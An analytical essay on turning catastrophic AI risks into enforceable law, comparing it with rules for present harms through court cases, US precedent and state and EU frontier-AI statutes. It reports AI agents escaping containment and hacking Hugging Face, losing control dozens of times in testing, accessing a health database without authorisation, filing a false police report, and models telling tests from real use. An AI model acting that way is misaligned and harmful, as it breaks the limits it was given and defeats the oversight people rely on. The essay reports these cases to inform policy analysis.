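# Turning future catastrophic AI risks into enforceable rules, compared with regulating present harms

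## What counts as a present harm, a catastrophic risk and an enforceable rule

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) because it already harms people and because it might one day help to cause death or destruction on a scale no product has caused before. Image generators produce sexual deepfakes of real women and children, and plaintiffs in US courts allege that hiring software discriminates and that chatbots have encouraged users to kill themselves. Legislators are now writing binding rules for both present harms and possible catastrophes, and they are finding the rules for catastrophes much harder to write.

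A *present harm* is an injury that AI is already causing to identifiable people. A *catastrophic risk* is the possibility of mass death or very large damage from AI. Several US texts set the threshold at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Rules on catastrophic risk mostly concern *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

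Those definitions mix three questions that are better kept separate: timing (whether the harm has happened), scale (how many people it affects and how badly) and certainty (how well anyone has measured it). Real cases can combine the answers in different ways, but people who contrast "present" with "future" harms tend to assume that harms that have already happened are small and well documented, and that those that haven't are vast and speculative.

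### Four cases

Derek Mobley says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using screening software from Workday, a maker of human-resources systems, and has been rejected every time. He is suing Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. It also told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace (2025), an employment-law site. That figure includes lawful rejections, but it shows that present harms can be large.

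The harm in the hiring case is not yet certain, because no court has found that the software discriminates. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin refused in June 2026 to throw out further claims, and that Workday replied that the allegations are false and its tools look only at qualifications. The article also notes that few such suits exist, perhaps because many applicants never learn that software screened them.

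A suicide linked to a chatbot is nearly the opposite case. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother's suit alleging that the design of OpenAI's chatbot led to her daughter's death. The harm is irreversible, has one victim and certainly occurred, but its cause is unsettled. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey of court dockets on a wellness app's website, found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The case that came closest was Megan Garcia's suit against the maker of the companion chatbot Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before trial. Classing a harm as present therefore doesn't remove the need to prove what caused it.

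In 2023, an AI agent breaking into a company's computers was still a forecast. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, listed "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities that could cause catastrophic harm" among the capabilities that future models might have, but judged that the models then on the market did not yet appear to have capabilities that severe. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own) escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) called it "the first significant autonomous AI hack". Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reports that Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

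The boundary moved along only one of the three lines. Autonomous intrusion was predicted and then happened within three years, but the catastrophic cyberattack that Anderljung and colleagues had in mind has not happened. Hugging Face suffered a present harm, and the ability that made it possible is also evidence about a catastrophic risk.

Legislators also had trouble classifying the break-in. Two members of Congress cited it as an example of what worried them when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only for a short list of events, including ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, and only outside "structured testing". The agent got loose during a security test, so on a plain reading the bill might not have required OpenAI to report the incident, though the sponsors' draft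 predates the news by three days.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, chiefly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. Their complaints cover both present harms and catastrophic risks, citing suicide and dangerous medical advice alongside rogue agents and the Hugging Face incident (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

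The last case is AI help with a biological weapon. Anderljung and colleagues worried about a model that would let a non-expert design and make one. They saw early signs in chemistry, where researchers had set a drug-discovery system to search for toxic molecules and it produced over 40,000 candidates, some of them known chemical weapons. Such a list is still far from a weapon, and even further from an epidemic. Two years later, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) still wrote that frontier systems "may soon" enable the malicious development of biological weapons, and that there was considerable uncertainty and disagreement about measuring such risks. Of the four cases, only this one fits the usual picture of a future harm in every respect, because it has not happened, it could kill enormous numbers of people, and nobody can measure it well.

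### Catastrophes that build up from smaller harms

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes the assumption, shared by the cases so far, that a catastrophe would be a single event. The paper is about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could not recover, which is narrower and graver than catastrophic risk. Kasirzadeh describes two routes to it. On the *decisive* route, an abrupt, large-scale event does the damage. The standard example is a superintelligent system that pursues a badly chosen goal and seizes whatever resources it needs. On the *accumulative* route, many smaller disruptions weaken institutions and markets over years, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes collapse.

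The two routes differ in mechanism as well as speed. The decisive route starts from a single AI system that reaches into everything and becomes harder to stop from outside as it grows more powerful. The accumulative route starts from many systems, none of which is an existential threat alone. Their effects spread through particular sectors and then reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs, and surveillance has eroded trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and governments busy with their own crises cannot cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

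Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is so interconnected that a local failure can become global within weeks, as COVID-19 did. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. This second reply seems only half satisfactory, because the paper leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, and without them the people monitoring can't tell when to raise the alarm. The scenario shows that the route is coherent but gives no estimate of how likely it is.

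Other researchers have nonetheless taken up the idea. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) examines existential risks from incremental AI development and traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2002 described a future in which slow evolutionary change erodes human values. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) applies it to labour, arguing that shrinking shared prosperity and impaired learning may look like short-term problems yet contribute to a catastrophic transition later.

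Kasirzadeh concludes that treating social and existential risks as a dichotomy is unsound. A political deepfake, for example, injures the person it depicts and may also slightly damage public trust. Kasirzadeh proposes central, international control of advanced AI development for decisive existential risks, and a network of sector regulators sharing data to catch accumulative ones. Distinguishing present harms from catastrophic risks is still somewhat useful to legislators, though. A court can compensate a deepfake's victim without deciding what deepfakes do to democracy, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications.

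### The five parts of an enforceable rule

An *enforceable rule* places a duty on a named party, and an authority or court can establish and punish a breach. It needs a *duty-holder*, who must obey; a *trigger*, the fact that brings a company or model under the rule; a *standard*, which sets what the duty-holder must do; *proof*, a way to show whether the duty-holder did it; and a *sanction*, with an enforcer to impose it. A text that lacks any one of these may still influence behaviour, but it cannot be enforced.

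The table shows the five parts for the Workday case, under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and for a catastrophe under SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. The state's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so it never became law, but it is a clear example of a rule against catastrophic risk.

| Part | Biased hiring tool (age-discrimination law) | Catastrophe from a frontier model (SB 1047) |
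|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Employers; Mobley argues that the duty also reaches a supplier to whom they delegate screening | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | A job application from a person aged 40 or over | More than 10^26 calculations in training, at a computing cost of at least $100 million |
| Standard | No selection practice with a significant disparate impact on older applicants | A safety plan, and reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage |
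| Proof | A significant disparity, the specific practice at issue, and a causal link between them | No adequate plan, or a lack of care that caused the harm |
| Sanction and enforcer | The remedies of federal wage law, in suits by the applicants | Money damages, in suits by the state attorney general |

It is easier to identify who must comply with a rule on catastrophic AI risk than with a rule on present harms. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten US firms at the frontier. By contrast, in a lawsuit over its hiring software, Workday has argued that it recommends nobody and that its customers decide how to use its tools. The court has let the claim proceed on the theory that those customers hand part of the hiring decision to the software.

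The trigger, however, is easier to define for present harms. An applicant's age is a plain fact, whereas a model's dangerousness has to be estimated, so the drafters of SB 1047 used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research had shown models above the threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing the trigger on a feature of the company instead, such as its yearly spending on AI research.

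With catastrophic risks, the hardest parts of enforcement are setting a standard and proving a breach. Mobley's lawyers can, in principle, compare how often Workday's system marks down older and younger applicants, because its past decisions are on record. A court would have no such record for judging whether a developer took "reasonable care" against an unprecedented event. An attorney general can check at any time whether a safety plan exists, but under SB 1047 could have sought damages for a critical harm only after the deaths or financial losses had occurred.

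Harm that accumulates does not fit well as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes chatbot conversations in which each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and avoids prohibited content. The damage comes from repeating replies that are each acceptable, so a rule that defines a violation as a single bad output would not cover it.

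### Acting before the harm and after it

Some rules apply before anyone is hurt, and others only afterwards. A *licence* is permission to do something that is otherwise forbidden, and the applicant must show that the conditions are met. A *stop order* blocks an activity that is otherwise lawful, and the government must show that the activity is dangerous. An audit checks a company's conduct while there is still time to correct it. *Liability* applies after an injury and obliges whoever caused the harm to pay for it. Fines can apply before or after an injury, since a regulator may fine a company for a death or for failing to publish a safety plan when nothing has gone wrong.

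Waiting until harm occurs has merits, because courts can work from facts and careful companies avoid most of the cost. But it requires a defendant who can pay and victims who know what happened to them, and many rejected job applicants do not. Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than two years after Garcia sued. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) cites revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits over the deaths of minors. If a company once worth a billion dollars can become insolvent while facing a few families' claims, damages seem an inadequate remedy for an event that kills thousands.

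Anderljung and colleagues give further reasons to act early on frontier models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is widely used, and copies may spread so far that no one can recall them. They therefore propose safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and either a supervisor that can punish violations or a licensing system. They present these measures as a complement to urgent action on the harms of current AI systems, and they concede that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a regulator to use.

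## Why a harm that has not happened is hard to regulate

Good reasons for acting early are of little use to a regulator who cannot defend the resulting rule. US law demands less evidence from legislatures than opponents of binding rules on catastrophic risk do, and there are ways to learn about a disaster before it happens, which these opponents overlook. They argue that a binding rule needs evidence, that evidence of a danger comes from harm it has already done, and that an unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases. They conclude that governments should wait or settle for voluntary promises.

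### Whether a rule needs evidence from past harm

How much evidence a rule needs depends on who makes it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Laws that restrict speech or other protected rights face a stricter test, but weak evidence alone would not make a state's cap on training computation unconstitutional. The burden of proof falls mainly on agencies, which must justify their regulations to courts, and on private plaintiffs, who must show an injury. Legislators still have to persuade voters and each other, so a lack of evidence is more of a political obstacle than a constitutional one.

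Engineers can also estimate the risk of a disaster that has not happened from the failure rates of a system's parts. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, when there had been hardly any accidents to count. Its engineers traced the chains of pump, valve and operator failures that could end in a meltdown and multiplied the failure rates along each chain. A review committee found in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted the next year. The method can still produce an estimate, but it needs components with known failure rates, and nobody has a comparable parts list for a frontier AI model.

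AI has caused no mass-casualty event, but it has produced near misses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is some evidence of how often containment fails. It is much weaker evidence of how often a failure would kill people, and almost no evidence about the risk from biological weapons, because a model can help someone make one without escaping containment.

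Past cases may also be a worse guide to present harms than the sceptical argument assumes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper on complex systems, argues that rules based on risk categories assume that regulators can list harms in advance and that companies will not change their behaviour while regulators act on the list. Paz writes that companies instead split up or relabel a system to keep it out of a high-risk category, or pass the risk to customers, and the harm moves to places where nobody is measuring it. Paz offers no data on how often this happens, and the simulations the paper recommends would need assumptions about behaviour that are hard to check. But if Paz is even partly right, the evidence for many present-harm rules is also weaker than it appears.

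A rule against an unprecedented catastrophe has to rest on models, near misses and expert judgement instead of a count of past cases. Whether that evidence is enough depends on the legal standard.

### What US courts have accepted

In the early 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the agency regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, objected that the agency had no proof that lead from exhaust had injured anyone. People also absorbed lead from food, water and paint, and no study had isolated the share that came from cars.

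In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four. The majority read "endanger" to mean something less than actual harm and did not require "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is precautionary and the science unsettled. It also held that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one. A rule on catastrophic risk would need the same reasoning. Under the decision, an agency may draw conclusions from incomplete data, trends and theoretical projections, but not from hunches or wild guesses, and only where the legislature has chosen precautionary words. Congress approved of this approach and in 1977 rewrote the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

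Four years after *Ethyl*, the Supreme Court was more demanding in the Benzene case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence about exposures near 10 parts per million. It argued that because no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, the limit should be as low as industry could manage. The Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion, which only four justices joined in full or in part, held that OSHA first had to find that the existing level posed a "significant risk" and that the new one would reduce it.

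Under that opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a glass of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. An agency may use cautious assumptions and rely on a reputable minority of scientists, and it does not need "anything approaching scientific certainty". But it may not impose the strictest feasible limit just because it cannot prove that a substance is safe. Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that this made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty. OSHA returned to the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with a numerical risk assessment, which it could produce because thousands of workers had already breathed benzene.

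The Benzene reference points also work poorly for catastrophes, because they describe the risk to one person. Suppose AI had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million Americans. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, but the yearly risk to each of about 340 million residents is 1 in 340,000. Over a 45-year working life, the risk is about 1 in 7,600, well below the one-in-a-thousand figure. A statute that copied the Benzene test without saying how to count a risk of many people dying at once could make such a danger look minor.

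Private plaintiffs find it harder than agencies to act against a harm that has not happened. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they believed the US government was probably intercepting their calls to contacts abroad. They had begun flying overseas to talk in person. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they had no *standing*, the right to bring a case. A threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and theirs depended on a chain of guesses about what officials and judges would do. They also could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm they only feared. In a footnote, the Court acknowledged that it had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead.

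*Clapper* allows people to sue in federal court over future injuries that are imminent and concrete. This excludes most people whose only complaint is that AI might one day kill everyone. But the ruling does not limit what Congress or an agency may regulate, and it does not bind state courts applying state law.

### Pricing a risk nobody can measure

Even where the law allows an agency to act, officials usually want to know whether a rule is worth its cost. The standard method multiplies the chance of a disaster by the number of deaths and by a money value for each death avoided. US agencies use values around $13 million. With a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a million deaths, the expected loss is

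0.001 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 billion a year.

At a chance of 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $130 million. A rule that costs $1 billion a year and removes the whole danger is worth far more than its cost on the first estimate, but far less on the second.

Officials can partly work around this with a *break-even analysis*, which calculates how likely the disaster must be for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. The Department of Homeland Security has used the method for rules against terrorism. In this example, the break-even probability is about 1 in 13,000 a year, but it rises to about 1 in 1,300 if the rule removes only a tenth of the danger, which seems more realistic. The method helps when all plausible estimates of the risk fall on the same side of the break-even point, but estimates of AI risk fall on both sides.

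Waiting for more data would not settle how likely a catastrophe is. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of *n* years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ruling out a *p* of 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence means bringing that figure below 5 per cent, which takes about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Ruling out 1 in 13,000 takes about 39,000. Both estimates assume that the yearly chance stays constant, but it may change as developers release more capable models every few months.

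The economist Martin Weitzman thought the problem was more fundamental than a missing number. His *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) concerns the *tail* of a probability distribution, which describes rare and extreme outcomes. A tail is thin if outcomes become unlikely much faster than they become bad, and fat if they don't. Suppose a disaster that kills 1,000 people has a yearly chance of 1 in 100, one that kills 10,000 has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and each further tenfold rise in deaths makes the event ten times rarer. Every step then adds ten expected deaths a year, so the total keeps growing until the disasters are large enough to kill everyone. If each step makes the event only five times rarer, the largest disasters account for most of the total.

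Weitzman showed that scarce data tends to produce fat tails, because someone with few observations is unsure even of how widely outcomes vary. When he combined a fat tail with the common economic assumption that the harm from losses grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero, the expected loss became infinite. He argued that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis may miss most of what matters because it leaves out the extremes, though he did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. He listed runaway computer systems among the other dangers to which this reasoning might apply.

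William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the infinite result needs both a very fat tail and boundless aversion to the worst outcome. It implies that people would pay almost anything to remove a minuscule chance of extinction, and they plainly don't. Putting a ceiling on the loss makes the sum finite, but the answer then depends on the ceiling, which amounts to a price for civilisation, and nobody can measure that either. And if each of the half a dozen dangers on Weitzman's own list justifies unlimited spending, the argument gives a government no way to decide which to deal with first. It seems more useful as a warning against trusting a low estimate than as a guide to how strict a rule should be.

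Precaution is the usual alternative to calculating a risk. In its strong form, the precautionary principle requires governments to regulate any possible serious danger, even when the evidence is speculative. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this forbids everything, including regulation, because regulation can also be dangerous. Blocking a drug may kill the patients it would have saved, and blocking AI systems may delay cures. He argued that the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some dangers and ignore others. Defenders reply that he attacked a version few of them hold. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that a sensible version of the principle would reject any precaution that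 creates dangers the principle would also condemn.

Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. Where the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign probabilities, he thinks it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, provided that the precaution's downsides aren't too great. This comes close to justifying strict AI rules, but ignoring probability gives great weight to any frightening scenario someone can describe, including one described by opponents of regulation. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of losing ground to China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Anyone who regards losing that race as a catastrophe faces a terrible worst case with or without strict rules, and has to go back to asking how likely each one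 is.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

AI researchers have had their own version of this argument. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, a 2025 article in *Science* by Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, argued that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. Among other measures, it recommended incentives for testing models before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring of harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws.

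*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had criticised the movement behind that article some months earlier, in response to a similar proposal from 2024. It argued that the available evidence gives a skewed picture of the dangers, because AI companies hold much of the relevant data and fund much of the research, and because diffuse harms are harder to study than discrete ones. A high standard of proof therefore leads governments to neglect some risks systematically. The paper also noted that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had called for more research to delay rules. It proposed that governments first use regulation to gather information, and listed 15 measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

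The practical proposals overlap a good deal, since both groups would make companies reveal more and neither wants officials to wait passively. They differ over what officials should infer while evidence is missing. Casper and his co-authors think it is missing partly because of who controls the research, so its absence does little to reassure them. That seems right for information companies hold, which a reporting rule can make them disclose. Their argument is less helpful for judging the chance of a catastrophe, which the companies don't know either.

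Government documents give some support to the worry that risks are neglected. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 18 reports that US state committees on AI had published. The reports systematically gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be superficial and vague. Drawing on earlier legal scholarship, the paper also notes that rules written before harm occurs can obscure the injuries that are hardest to quantify, including those suffered by marginalised groups. A demand for numbers can therefore disadvantage people who are already being harmed as well as those worried about catastrophe. Legislators may weigh the risks differently from the committees, however.

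The second *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities advance quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. According to the report, tests before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. More testing will therefore not automatically resolve the dilemma. Some rules are easier to reverse than others, however. Repealing a useless reporting duty leaves far less damage behind than repealing a ban that has already delayed a generation of products.

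### The November 2026 suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California state court in San Francisco. They want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop AI systems from running or directing research into more capable ones. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no ruling as of 13 November.

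With no disaster to cite, the plaintiffs rely on the defendants' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, predicting in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Spread evenly over a century, that would be nearly 3 in 1,000 a year, easily enough to justify the $1 billion rule. But Amodei's phrase does not specify a million deaths, and his figure is a judgement, not a measurement. The statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but weaker evidence of its size. If such statements were enough to win a case, executives would have a strong reason to stop giving warnings.

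The groups say they were injured because they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In a federal court, *Clapper* would be a serious obstacle, because the groups chose to spend those resources in response to a threat. California's Unfair Competition Law has a different test, which since 2004 has required private plaintiffs to show an injury in fact and a loss of money or property caused by the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court held that staff time can count as such a loss when an organisation diverts it to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission, though money spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

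The groups therefore have a plausible basis for suing, although they must still link their losses to each defendant. The incidents at the start of the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, such as unauthorised access to an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police, involve systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta could reasonably question whether it caused any loss of staff time.

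Next, the groups need a business practice that is unlawful or unfair. To call a practice unlawful under this statute, a plaintiff has to find another law that it breaks. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape control. No California statute outright forbids building a superintelligence. Hacking is the easiest of the five to match with an existing law, but California's main computer-crime statute punishes *knowing* access, and the companies can say they neither ordered nor expected the intrusions.

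The complaint also argues that the companies are creating a *public nuisance*, an interference with health or property that affects a whole community. According to Claims Journal, it relies on both past incidents and potential future harm. A court can use nuisance law to stop a threatened injury, but it would still have to decide how probable the injury must be. The "unfair" branch of the statute raises a similar problem, since one of the tests that California courts use weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge applying that test would need some estimate of the probability of harm, which no regulator has been able to supply.

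Even a judge who accepted all this might hesitate to grant the order. California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when that would require them to decide complex questions of economic policy, and freezing five companies' research would raise such questions. The companies can also argue that the legislature has already dealt with frontier models by requiring published safety frameworks. This doesn't make them immune, because under California precedent a legislature's failure to ban something is not permission to do it, but it may persuade a judge to leave the matter to lawmakers. Lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* are sceptical about suing before a disaster happens. In a commentator's analysis, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of control problems substantial but the case for this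 order considerably harder to make. He also points out that people don't fully understand aircraft or medicines either, and use them because they can manage the risks.

California's attorney general is using the same statute, along with nuisance law, in the suit over Hugging Face. The state doesn't have to show that it lost money, and the attack at the center of the suit, which involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, has already happened. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". A court can decide whether these allegations are true, and order better containment, without estimating the probability of human extinction.

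## How catastrophic-risk laws define a violation

Legislators can also write duties that a court can check against documents, so that judges don't have to estimate the odds of a disaster. California's legislature first passed a bill prohibiting unreasonable risk, but the governor vetoed it. The state then settled for requiring AI companies to publish safety plans and follow them, and New York and Illinois have largely copied that approach. However, it lets the companies decide much of what the law requires of them.

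### From reasonable care to a published plan

The final text of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm", such as mass casualties. It also prohibited them from releasing a model while such a risk remained.

Under reasonable care, an ordinary standard in accident law, a judge or jury compares what the defendant did with what a careful person would have done. This works for drivers and surgeons because people know a lot about how to drive and operate carefully. That knowledge is missing for frontier models, so the bill listed four things for a court to consider: the quality of the developer's safety plan, how closely the developer followed it, how the plan compared with rivals' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.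 None of these was conclusive, so a company could follow its plan fully and still lose if a court decided that the plan was inadequate.

For a violation that caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction.

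In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

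Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, on 29 September 2025. The law kept the computing threshold he had criticised but dropped the standard of reasonable care. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework on ten subjects. These include how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The law doesn't specify which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are good enough.

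A court applying SB 53 therefore has to decide whether the developer published a framework, did what the framework promised, told the truth about it and reported certain incidents on time, but not whether the model was too dangerous to release. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it had concluded was very dangerous. The drawback of SB 53 is that it allows such a release, as long as the developer's framework does too and the developer describes the risk honestly.

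An earlier version of SB 53 also required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law requires none. According to a separate Assembly analysis, Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in much the same way. The original bill barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor negotiated amendments with lawmakers before signing the act in December 2025, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, has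 no such prohibition and follows SB 53 closely.

### How the four laws differ

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets the standard itself, so a company could violate it even if it followed its own plan perfectly. The Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, its term for the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, and keep the models secure. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains these duties in more detail.

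| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | AI Act (EU), systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; Commission can fine from August 2026 |
| Computing trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Same | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
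| Revenue trigger | More than $500 million a year for the framework duty | Same | Same | None |
| Standard | Publish a safety framework and follow it; make no materially false statements | Same | Same | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
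| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly | None in the Act; the code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services handles reports and writes rules | State attorney general; the emergency management agency also receives reports | European Commission |

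The laws differ most in their penalties. For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, while the maximum for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million. However, Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a draft federal bill, notes that the state laws don't clearly cap the penalties for a continuing violation, so an attorney general might be able to charge several violations for a single day.

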